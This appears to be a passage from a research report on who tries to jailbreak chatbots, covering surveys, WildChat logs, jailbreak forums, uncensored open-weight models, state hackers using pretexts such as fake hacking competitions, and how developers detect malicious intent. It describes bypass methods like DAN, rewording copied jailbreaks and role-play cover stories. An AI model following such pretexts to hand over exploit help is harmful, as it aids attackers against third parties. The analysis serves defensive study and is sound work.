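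A severe actor may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its biology classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company, and lists the theft of such a user's access among the routes it worries about. The August report disclosed a larger, unintended gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without the biology filters over eleven months. About 50,000 people took part, by thezvi's account, and the filters were off because the traffic was labelled as internal. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made other similar mistakes. It now rates the risk from biological weapons as low, and has revised its February rating of "very low" to match.

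## How large, skilled and persistent the group is

The argument from number depends on how many people try to bypass safeguards, and the argument for focusing on severe actors depends on whether most of the others soon stop. The best evidence on both points dates from 2023 and 2024. Since then, safeguards have become much stronger, Reddit has closed a very large jailbreaking forum, and models without safeguards have become easy to get.

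### About one British adult in ten

In mid-2024, 35.7% of the British adults whom Grosse and Ebert screened used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 weekly users in the main survey, 231 had tried to get past a refusal. Multiplying the two shares gives

0.357 × (231 ÷ 906) ≈ 0.09

or about one adult in eleven. With the 28% that Grosse and Ebert also give for the second share, the result is just under one in ten. Britain has roughly 54 million adults, so about five million of them had tried.

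About half of these people had tried only once (114, against 117 who had tried several times), so about one adult in twenty had done it repeatedly. The survey didn't record what respondents meant by "several times", which could cover both three attempts in one evening and attempts every week.

The estimate leaves out everyone under 18 and anyone who used a chatbot less than weekly, but includes people who only got around a mistaken refusal. The share of weekly users may also be slightly too high, because 43 people who passed the screening said in the main survey that they didn't use chatbots. One in ten is probably the right order of magnitude, but the exact figure is uncertain.

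It also needs some adjustment to describe 2026. Grosse and Ebert expected weekly use to keep rising, and people who take up chatbots later may be less inclined to play with them. Refusals have also become rarer on some subjects and more common on others, such as biology. If weekly use had doubled to about 70% of adults and the share of those users who had tried had fallen to 15%, they would still make up about one in ten adults. No later survey appears to have repeated the question.

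Another difficulty is that respondents reported whether they had *ever* tried. Somebody who got round a refusal in 2023 and never did it again would still answer yes today, so the total would hardly fall even if the whole group lost interest. A threat model needs the number of people who try in a given month, and there seems to be no published figure for that.

### What people typed

Logs of real conversations don't depend on users' memory or honesty. The best-known public collection is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers gave users free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, in exchange for permission to publish the chats.

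Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two automatic detectors of toxic text, one of them OpenAI's, over *WildChat*, their collection of chatbot conversations. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. Nearly nine in ten of the messages OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. That detector flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection.

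*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined these two collections with four others, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. In about 5% of them the user's side was toxic, and Creo and colleagues call these jailbreak attempts. They call an attempt successful if the model's side was toxic too, which happened in a third of these cases.

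Under this definition, a plain request for erotica counts as an attempt even though the user hasn't tried any trick. A politely worded question about explosives may not count at all. The percentages therefore show how often people ask for or write offensive and sexual text, which is at best a rough guide to how often they try to bypass a safety policy.

The people who use such sites are also unusual. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), anonymous public chat sites typically see more jailbreak attempts than commercial services like ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved generating fiction, including erotica, and that very heavy users dominated it. A few hundred devoted readers of AI erotica could therefore raise the rate for the whole collection.

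Zhao and colleagues have a narrower measure that is more useful here. They picked out the seven most prominent jailbreaks in WildChat and counted how often each appeared and from how many users, whom they identified by IP address. Added together, the seven appeared 9,845 times and came from at most 1,297 of the 204,736 addresses, or about 0.6%. (The true number is lower if some people used more than one.)

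This is about one-fortieth of the share of weekly users in the British survey who had tried to get past a refusal. Some of the gap exists because the survey covered everything a person had ever done with any chatbot, while WildChat covers one website. But much of the gap is probably real. Most people who want to get round a refusal seem to reword their request or argue with the model, and only a small minority find a ready-made jailbreak.

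Persistence also varied by jailbreak. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, was the most famous jailbreak of the period, and 531 users tried it, about four times each. It produced a flagged reply only 16% of the time. A jailbreak for writing erotica had 211 users, who used it about 18 times each and got a flagged reply 62% of the time. Apparently, many people tried DAN to see what would happen, while those who wanted erotica kept using a jailbreak that worked.

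IP addresses are an unreliable way to count people, since a household or university can share one and a single person can have several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, advises caution with any per-user figure from WildChat. It also found that automated bulk requests had inflated later versions of the dataset, so the newer data can't simply be used to extend these counts to the present.

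### Many copiers and few makers

Zhao and colleagues noticed that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of where the online jailbreaks came from. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

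The researchers traced the jailbreaks to 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts (3.5%) kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

Far more people read these posts than wrote them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, but the researchers found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts, a little over 1% of members. Even some of those accounts may have been passing on other people's work.

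Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". Each cluster is a set of prompts, and one person could contribute to several. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days on average, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. The prompts that spread probably did so because they worked.

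Five of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer more than 95% of the forbidden questions. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That figure doesn't measure how long the developer took to close the jailbreak after it became public, because a prompt can stay online long after it stops working, and the tests used fixed versions of the models from March 2023.

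Against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Somebody who pasted an old jailbreak into the new version would usually have failed, but had a good chance if they edited it first. This made the 28 persistent accounts important despite their small number, because one of them could update a jailbreak for thousands of people who would never have edited it themselves.

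### How much skill it takes

Copying a jailbreak takes almost no skill, and in 2023 writing a new one apparently didn't take much either. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to create jailbreaks by hand. Even inexperienced participants often succeeded, although those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher did somewhat better. Some participants used methods absent from the 448 jailbreaks the researchers had collected online.

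The results are better evidence of what ordinary people could do than of what they usually do, because participants in a jailbreaking study have a task to complete, while a bored person at home can give up after a couple of refusals. Yu and colleagues' own tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which had much weaker safeguards than current models. Their human judges assessed whether an answer got past the restrictions and how detailed it was, but a detailed answer can still be wrong.

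Creo and colleagues similarly infer from their logs that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication, and that developers therefore need not expect an endless arms race with them. They compared the conversations they counted as jailbreaks with ordinary ones on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability, and found almost no difference. The average effect was 0.016 on a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap completely) to 1 (they don't overlap at all).

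This may well be true, but the evidence for it is weak. If many of the supposed jailbreaks are just crude requests, they will look like ordinary conversation. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users themselves had labelled as jailbreaks, and found that they were about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts and grew longer over the year.

By 2025, copied jailbreaks worked much less well. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May of that year. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewritten versions on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of the tests clearly produced harmful content. The models clearly refused in 52.9% and gave an ambiguous or partial answer in most of the rest.

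The 2.0% can't be compared directly with Shen and colleagues' much higher rates, since some of the 71 rewrites probably spoiled prompts that would have worked unchanged. A large share of the results were also ambiguous, and some of these may have been partial answers that would satisfy a casual user. Still, it seems likely that a jailbreak copied from a forum in 2025 would usually have failed on a leading model. On the best-defended topics, where AISI's experts needed hours, a casual user would have had almost no chance.

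### What became of the forums

The places where people share jailbreaks have changed several times. In the first half of 2023, people mostly used Reddit and Discord. From September of that year, prompt-collection websites supplied at least three-quarters of the new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data. JailbreakChat, one of the early sites, had already stopped updating in May.

Yet the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 users by December 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Reddit banned it on 18 December, apparently without warning. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the ban notice cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Some members speculated that Reddit wanted to protect its business with AI companies.

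There may be a simpler explanation. The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED into a Reddit thread where users traded ways to make image generators undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody did. Reddit removed the posts after WIRED reported them, and a spokesperson said it had banned the forum where the thread appeared. The Star doesn't name the forum, but the dates suggest it was the same one. If so, the forum closed while some members were abusing strangers, though a great many others were curious and harmless.

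The figure of 229,000 is a count of people who had joined at some point. It is a poor guide to how many were active, because joining a forum takes one click. After the ban, some members moved to Discord servers, where outsiders can see much less, and others took their prompts to decentralised platforms. At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking its AI services from 15 January 2026. The ban and the new terms probably put off some newcomers, but they also made the remaining group harder to count.

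### Giving up, pushing on or moving elsewhere

When safeguards improve, a casual user can give up, try harder, switch to a less strict service or download a model that doesn't refuse. No published study appears to have followed the same people through such a change.

OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023, and the share of toxic replies in the WildChat dataset dropped sharply. Creo and colleagues found that users' prompts hardly changed in toxicity or complexity over the following months. Users generally seem to have kept asking for the same things in the same way, though they got fewer of them. But the overall figures could have stayed level while some people left and others arrived, and the safeguards of 2023 were far easier to bypass than those of 2026.

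Leaving has become much easier since then. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own machine. Other people then remove the training that makes these open-weight models refuse. By late 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and a model doesn't need to be the latest to write a sex scene or a string of insults. Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that altered open models didn't reduce the incentive to jailbreak commercial ones, because open models were worse and the larger ones needed 100 to 200 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, but that argument is weaker now.

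10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, released on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers released about 89 a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced removing safeguards to a single command, and about 338 a month after that. Many of the models are small enough to run on a good laptop.

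As with jailbreaks, a few people produce much of the supply. Most of the roughly 1,055 producers had released only one model, while three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that ordinary computers can run. These copies stay available even if Hugging Face removes the original, so a user who has given up on jailbreaking ChatGPT doesn't depend on any one supplier.

It is harder to tell who uses them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built around such models. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%, and others included role-play and erotic storytelling. The researchers classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They counted applications, each of which may have thousands of users or none.

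Download counts are not a much better measure. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each. But only about 8% had more than 10,000 downloads, so a small share of the models must account for most of the total. One person or automated system can also download the same model many times.

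New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to software that made the models much simpler to install. People may have chosen them for convenience, privacy or free access, so the growth does not prove that stricter safeguards drove people away from commercial chatbots.

There is better evidence that particular groups move to less restricted tools. The 4chan users who make sexual images turned to downloadable models partly because the mainstream generators had become stricter, and some Character.AI users looked for an app without a filter. At the criminal end, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a hacking forum now carries advertisements for Luciferus, a subscription service offered as an alternative to jailbreaking those two chatbots.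 All of these people wanted the output, whereas people who play for the challenge are more likely to keep trying, join a contest or lose interest than to switch.

### The figures that are missing

Asking a new sample Grosse and Ebert's questions every year would show whether the group is growing. The results would be more useful if the questions covered the past month as well as "ever", separated safety refusals from error messages, and covered whether people had used a model without safeguards.

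Developers could supply much of the remaining data. Anthropic's reported flag rate for its weapons classifiers covers one narrow subject and counts exchanges instead of people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many accounts try to get round a refusal. They could report the share of accounts that do so each month, the share still doing it three months later, and how both figures change when a safeguard becomes stricter. If these shares fell, only the survey could show whether people had lost interest or downloaded an uncensored model, because both would look the same in a company's logs.

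## Whether casual users' discoveries reach people who mean harm

When somebody posts a jailbreak for fun, anyone who finds the post can use it, including people with harmful plans. Casual users could therefore matter to security even if none of them ever harmed anybody. But several things have to happen before a hobbyist's jailbreak helps a malicious actor:

1. A casual user finds a jailbreak that works.
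2. The user posts it.
3. Other people copy it and pass it on.
4. A malicious actor tries it before the developer closes it.
5. The model's answers are good enough to help.

There is plenty of evidence, at least from 2023, that untrained people can write jailbreaks and that jailbreaks spread to ordinary users. Untrained participants wrote working jailbreaks for Yu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues collected over a thousand that people had shared, and Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of such prompts in ordinary users' chats. There is less evidence about malicious actors, and most of it comes from the companies whose models they used. These companies can read the prompts but publish only what they choose to.

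### State-backed hackers with copied jailbreaks

The clearest case of malicious actors using public jailbreaks comes from *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), in which Google Threat Intelligence Group examined how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google already tracked these groups by their servers and other technical traces, so it could match them to accounts and read what they had typed. It found hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users.

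In a handful of cases, the hackers pasted in a public jailbreak and added a short request of their own, such as one for ransomware. All of these attempts failed. One group attached some programming tasks to a copied jailbreak. Gemini wrote a harmless script that converted data from one format to another, but refused when the group asked for the same thing in a different programming language. The group then used another public jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up.

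Other groups just reworded a refused request or sent it again, also without success. Google saw no original or persistent attempts to get past the safeguards. So government-backed hackers treated jailbreaks much as most people in WildChat treated DAN, trying a ready-made one a few times and moving on.

Google doesn't say who wrote the jailbreaks that these groups copied. Its example of a public jailbreak comes from a collection posted under the name "elder-plinius", apparently the enthusiast Pliny the Liberator, but it doesn't claim that the hackers used that jailbreak. The findings also cover a single chatbot and only the groups that Google could recognise. Google has an interest in reporting that its safeguards held, though later that year it also reported cases where they hadn't.

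### Later bypasses were mostly home-made

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system it had already broken into. Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave it information that could help exploit the system. The group went on to use the same excuse for many other requests. An Iranian group got help by posing as a student with a university project or as the author of a paper on security.

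These excuses worked where copied jailbreaks had failed earlier in the year, but the hackers probably didn't need to get them from casual users. The Chinese group seems to have learned from being refused, and anyone can think of pretending to be a student. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that hackers were still using simple role-play of this kind, such as telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

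Some malicious actors use what others share in good faith. The same edition describes hackers experimenting with a public add-on for Anthropic's coding tool. The add-on contains lessons from more than 85,000 real software flaws that a Chinese bug bounty site collected between 2010 and 2016. It is meant to make the model better at finding flaws, not to jailbreak it. But the example shows that hackers look through public collections for useful material, so they would probably notice a jailbreak that worked well.

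Much malicious use needs no jailbreak. According to Google, malicious actors mostly use chatbots as other people do, for research and for fixing technical problems. Google also found a piece of malware that requests part of its own code from Gemini while it runs. Without context, these requests look like ordinary programming questions and give no grounds for refusal.

Access to accounts may be a bigger problem for these actors than refusals. Google described groups that register accounts automatically, use up free trials and switch to new accounts. In September 2026, it reported that attackers were stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, describes criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters who took AI access keys from companies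 they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives them a working account in someone else's name, which they can't get from a hobbyist's prompt.

Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. The account covers the group's tools and targets in detail, but not how the group got Claude to take part. The group could have used a public jailbreak, a cover story or a series of requests that each looked innocent, so the case isn't evidence for or against the idea that hobbyists' discoveries helped the group.

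### What the resale services sell

People who don't want to get past safeguards themselves can pay for a service that claims to have done it for them. If these services used jailbreaks from hobbyist forums, every customer could benefit from a single post. The two services described in the most detail work quite differently from each other.

The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as a private, custom-built AI that could write malware and scam messages. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected through freely available software. According to the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Xanthorox relied on "jailbroken" access to these products, and Google had disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to the service. Google doesn't say where the jailbreaks came from. The sellers may have copied them from a forum or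 written their own.

Luciferus appeared in August 2026 on the hacking forum Exploit. The security company Sophos, whose findings Markovic reports, thinks it is probably a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, though with low confidence. The seller claims to have their own 120-billion-parameter model, but Sophos couldn't verify this. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum and about $22 to $47 on the service's website. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. Sophos received an explanation in Russian and some source code but didn't run the code, so it is unclear whether the program works.

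A hobbyist's jailbreak is less useful to a seller whose model never refuses, because that seller doesn't need a supply of new jailbreaks. Xanthorox could lose its service whenever Google blocked a jailbreak or closed an account. Luciferus doesn't have this weakness if it runs on a model that never refuses, and Sophos expects services of this type to last longer.

Hobbyists may still help these sellers in another way. Many of the people who strip the safeguards from open-weight models publish the results for anyone to download, and a seller could offer one through a website and charge for access. Sophos hasn't shown that Luciferus started this way. But hobbyists' work would reach criminals more easily this way than through a forum jailbreak, because no company can restore the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

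### How often a universal jailbreak is public

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worries most about casual users' discoveries reaching people who mean harm. Of the universal jailbreaks that still produce good answers, it is most concerned about those that are "publicly known", meaning that a person could easily find them by searching the web for a word like "jailbreak".

In May 2025, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* predicted that such a jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. Over the next nine months, that would have allowed one to two months of exposure. By February 2026, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for the classifiers that guard these subjects.

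This is good evidence that hobbyists weren't sharing working methods on the open web. It is weaker evidence about private groups, because a jailbreak that circulated only on a closed Discord server, like those some members of the banned Reddit forum moved to, wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition of public. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets and hidden forums, and they found no universal jailbreaks there either. But it admits that it can't tell whether there were none or the firms failed to get into the right places.

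Models without such classifiers were much more vulnerable. Anthropic wrote in February that many effective universal jailbreaks were widely known for most AI models of the time. Seemingly in conflict with this, prompts from forums clearly succeeded only 2% of the time in tests by Gasmi and colleagues. The difference may be partly because professional researchers' jailbreaks work better than the ones hobbyists share. The three examples that Anthropic cites are all research papers, one of them its own. Casual users are therefore not the source of every public jailbreak.

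Repairs have been slower than Anthropic hoped. Its 2025 plan allowed one to ten days for adjusting a classifier, and weeks or months for building a new kind of defence. By February 2026 it had fixed all but the latest of the jailbreaks testers had found, though it didn't publish how long this took. These jailbreaks were private, so the delay may have harmed nobody, but an equally slow repair of a public one would give people plenty of time to copy it.

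The method itself can be fast. Anthropic has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then trains a new classifier to recognise them. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing by date and trained only on variations of the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result took another hour or two, although putting a new classifier into use could take days. The same people probably wrote prompts in both halves, which would make the later attacks easier to anticipate than a stranger's. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%.

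### Whether the answers are good enough

A malicious actor who gets a working jailbreak in time may still get poor answers. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the answers that passed had on average about 70% as many important details (such as a temperature or the right starting material) as answers from a model without safeguards. They scored lower than the unrestricted model's answers on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other. The gap probably exaggerates how much jailbreaks degrade answers, as Anthropic points out, because players moved on as soon as an answer passed.

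Using a jailbreak on new questions also took more work than pasting it in. The four people who passed all eight levels each needed at least 33 hours. After answering seven questions, each of them still needed at least three hours for the last one. Someone who copied their method from a forum would also lack the challenge's automated grader, so they might not notice if a crucial detail was wrong.

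Anthropic tested the effect on real tasks with 24 people who had a scientific education but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

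Eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks are equally useless. But this jailbreak came from a professional and gave novices no measurable help, which makes it less likely that a hobbyist's would help them much. The classifiers have also improved since then. When Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack the newer system for more than 1,700 hours, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The American think tank CNAS (2026) considers this the first time Anthropic's approach had blocked all universal jailbreaks.

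All of this applies to weapons, where an answer has to be accurate and complete, but much crime doesn't require that. In a campaign that Google first saw in December 2025, criminals got several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to write believable instructions for fixing a common computer problem. The instructions told the reader to paste in a command, which installed malware. The criminals then advertised links to the chats. The chatbots only had to produce something that looked like ordinary technical advice, so a jailbreak that halved their ability in chemistry would not have hindered the criminals.

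### For and against publishing jailbreaks

Whether hobbyists should post the jailbreaks they find depends partly on who else already has them. If a criminal has secretly found the same jailbreak, a public post lets the developer fix it, and the criminal loses the advantage. The fix may also block similar methods that nobody has reported. Posting a jailbreak also immediately ends any trade in it. Such trade is already difficult. Anthropic argues that a seller would need every customer to keep the secret, even though any of them could report the jailbreak for a bounty.

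A public post may also get faster attention than a private report. Anthropic decides how and when to respond to a jailbreak based partly on whether it is widely known. A tester who reports one confidentially may therefore wait longer for a fix, and in the meantime anyone else who finds the jailbreak can use it.

On the other hand, most people who would misuse a jailbreak couldn't have found it themselves or wouldn't have spent the time. The state-backed groups of January 2025 didn't write their own, and few criminals would put in the 33 hours that the quickest winner of Anthropic's challenge needed. A public post lets them use a jailbreak without doing that work. Anthropic seems to share this concern. According to SecurityBrief UK, its examples of the highest level on its severity scale include a publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards for many hacking tasks. Fixing a jailbreak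 may not end the problem either, since in 2023 small wording changes were often enough to make an old one work again.

The case for publishing a bypass method is strongest when the developer runs the model on its own servers and repairs it within days. The case is weak for small services that rarely update their models, and weaker still for open-weight models. Private reporting through a bug bounty avoids most of the exposure if the developer acts on the report. Publishing the method after the repair would still give other defenders much of the benefit.

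### The missing link

The step from a hobbyist's post to a malicious actor's successful use of it is the least documented. The copied jailbreaks that Google caught in January 2025 failed, and the bypasses that worked later were either of unknown origin or apparently made by the people who used them. No one can trace a jailbreak from a casual user to a crime in any of these cases, so any estimate of how often this happens is a guess.

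Developers could find out fairly easily whether casual users' discoveries reach people who mean harm. When they close a malicious account, they can compare its prompts with the main public collections of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues used much the same method to identify well-known jailbreaks in a set of a million conversations. A company could report what share of the malicious accounts it closed had used a public jailbreak, how long the jailbreak had been online by then, and whether it worked. The share would be a minimum, because matching would miss methods that people share in private or rewrite thoroughly, but it would still be far better evidence than what is available now.

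## Whether defenders can tell play from malice

A developer who wants to close malicious accounts first has to distinguish them from the accounts of people who are curious, bored or annoyed by a refusal. This is hard because both groups often type the same words and the harmless group is far larger. Even with a good detector, most of the people flagged will be harmless, so a flag alone can justify only a mild response.

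### What one message can reveal

"I want him dead by Friday" could be a villain's line in a novel, a joke about a colleague, or a real plan to kill someone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which explains how the company deals with violence, lists several harmless reasons for writing about it, including fiction, history, politics and fear after a news story. Someone who means harm can also leave out details that would reveal their intent. OpenAI accepts that its automated systems may flag something without "fully capturing intent or nuance".

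Developers therefore look at other signals, including the subject of the request. Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover weapons and some biology and hacking, where a wrong guess about intent could do the most harm. But curious people also ask about bombs, so the subject helps developers judge how severe the harm could be without telling them what the person wants.

OpenAI also looks for repetition, because messages that seem harmless one at a time can form a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. This approach is suited to detecting the long weapons projects that Anthropic worries about most. But hobbyists can be just as persistent. A few of those Shen and colleagues traced refined jailbreaks for months. Repetition therefore helps defenders identify people who tried something only once, but not tell a dedicated hobbyist from a criminal.

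Links between accounts help mainly after a ban. OpenAI tries to close banned users' other accounts and stop those users from opening new ones. Coming back under another name shows determination, although someone who lost their account over a joke and misses the chatbot might do the same.

The best evidence usually comes from outside the chat, where developers can see very little. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of a case in Florida, describes a financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the conversations, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. Local detectives then compared the chats with text messages he had sent the woman, and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The chats alone might have been fantasy, but the police could check them against how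 he was treating the woman.

### Why most flagged accounts are harmless

Suppose that 100,000 accounts try to get past a safeguard in one week, and 100 of them belong to malicious actors. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 others would flag 90 accounts correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so under 2% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

In general, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious is

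s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of accounts that are malicious, which is 0.001 in this example. The detector catches a share s of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Because b is small, false flags far outnumber correct ones. Catching every malicious account would add only ten correct flags, and just under 2% of all flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.09%.

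The detector is still useful for choosing which accounts to review. Staff would find 90 malicious accounts by reviewing all 5,085 that it flagged, but they would have to review about 90,000 picked at random to find as many. It would be a very poor basis for automatic bans, because the other 4,995 flagged accounts are not malicious.

Restricting the detector to severe subjects, such as weapons, can greatly change the result. The catch rate and false-flag rate are the same in every column of the table. In the second column, half of the malicious accounts and 2,000 harmless ones ask about severe subjects. In the third, those subjects are popular with curious people, so 20,000 harmless accounts ask about them.

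| Illustrative figures | All subjects | Severe subjects | Severe subjects that attract the curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts covered | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless accounts covered | 99,900 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| False flags | 4,995 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are malicious | 1.8% | 31% | 4.3% |

In the second column, nearly a third of the flags are correct, and staff have only 145 accounts to review. But the detector ignores the other 50 malicious accounts, which might belong to fraudsters or people making sexual images of a classmate, so other safeguards have to deal with them.

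The third column is plausible because people who play against refusals, as in Willison's game, often pick a target because it is forbidden. The false-flag rate may also be higher on severe subjects, where a student's honest question can look like a dangerous one. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests the harmless group is very large, but there are no public data on how many malicious accounts are mixed in with it.

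OpenAI has published one real example of how reducing false flags makes each flag more reliable. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), partners tested a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which flagged 48% fewer images but caught just as many abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which matches the reported doubling. The classifier has an easier task than a detector of intent, since it only has to judge what an image shows.

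### A game as a cover story

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that some state-backed hackers had pretended their requests were part of a hacking competition, and that one of them kept up the story for several weeks.

Anyone can easily claim to be playing, so the claim is weak evidence of innocence. It should make a developer less suspicious only if malicious actors make it less often than harmless people do. If mentioning a game relaxed a safeguard, malicious actors would soon learn to mention one, and the claim would lose whatever value it had as evidence.

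It would also be a mistake to treat a user's claim to be in a hacking competition as a sign of guilt. Google points out that the same questions would be harmless from a real competitor, and such competitions are a common way to learn security skills.

A developer can often avoid having to tell play from malice by considering what harm the output could do. If somebody wants instructions for raising the dead, the model can play along whether or not the person is joking. If they want working malware to use against a named company, the answer should be the same whether or not they say it is for a competition. OpenAI is applying this idea to past mass attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about the attacks and the weapons used in them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI then doesn't have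 to guess a user's motives, but historians will also get less detail.

People with a legitimate need for dangerous material can offer better evidence of it than a claim made in a chat. Anthropic, for example, grants exemptions from its weapons classifiers only after manually checking the user's organisation and its security practices.

### From refusal to police referral

How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what a flag triggers. If the detector in the example above triggers a refusal, 4,995 harmless people don't get an answer, which is annoying but tolerable, whereas sending the police to visit them would be a disaster. Developers therefore use a range of responses. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a policy page updated in July 2026, says the company considers the severity of the violation, past or repeated violations and legal requirements when it chooses a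 response.

The mildest response is a refusal or a less detailed answer. Under the changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT also becomes more cautious with misusable information when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Users may not notice that an answer is weaker than usual. Anthropic did not promise to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request until after a backlash in June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users who know about a downgrade can at least explain what they meant or complain.

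The next step is a warning, which OpenAI describes as a notice, not a suspension. Continued violations can lead to restrictions or the loss of the account. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes violate its policy. It warns companies that build products on Claude based on violations across their whole account, so violations by a few playful customers could count against the entire account.

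If a user asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children, OpenAI automatically suspends the account for 24 hours and shows a warning screen that directs the user to specialised support. Repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes these measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A teenager who acts out one shooting after another with a chatbot character could plausibly trigger this.

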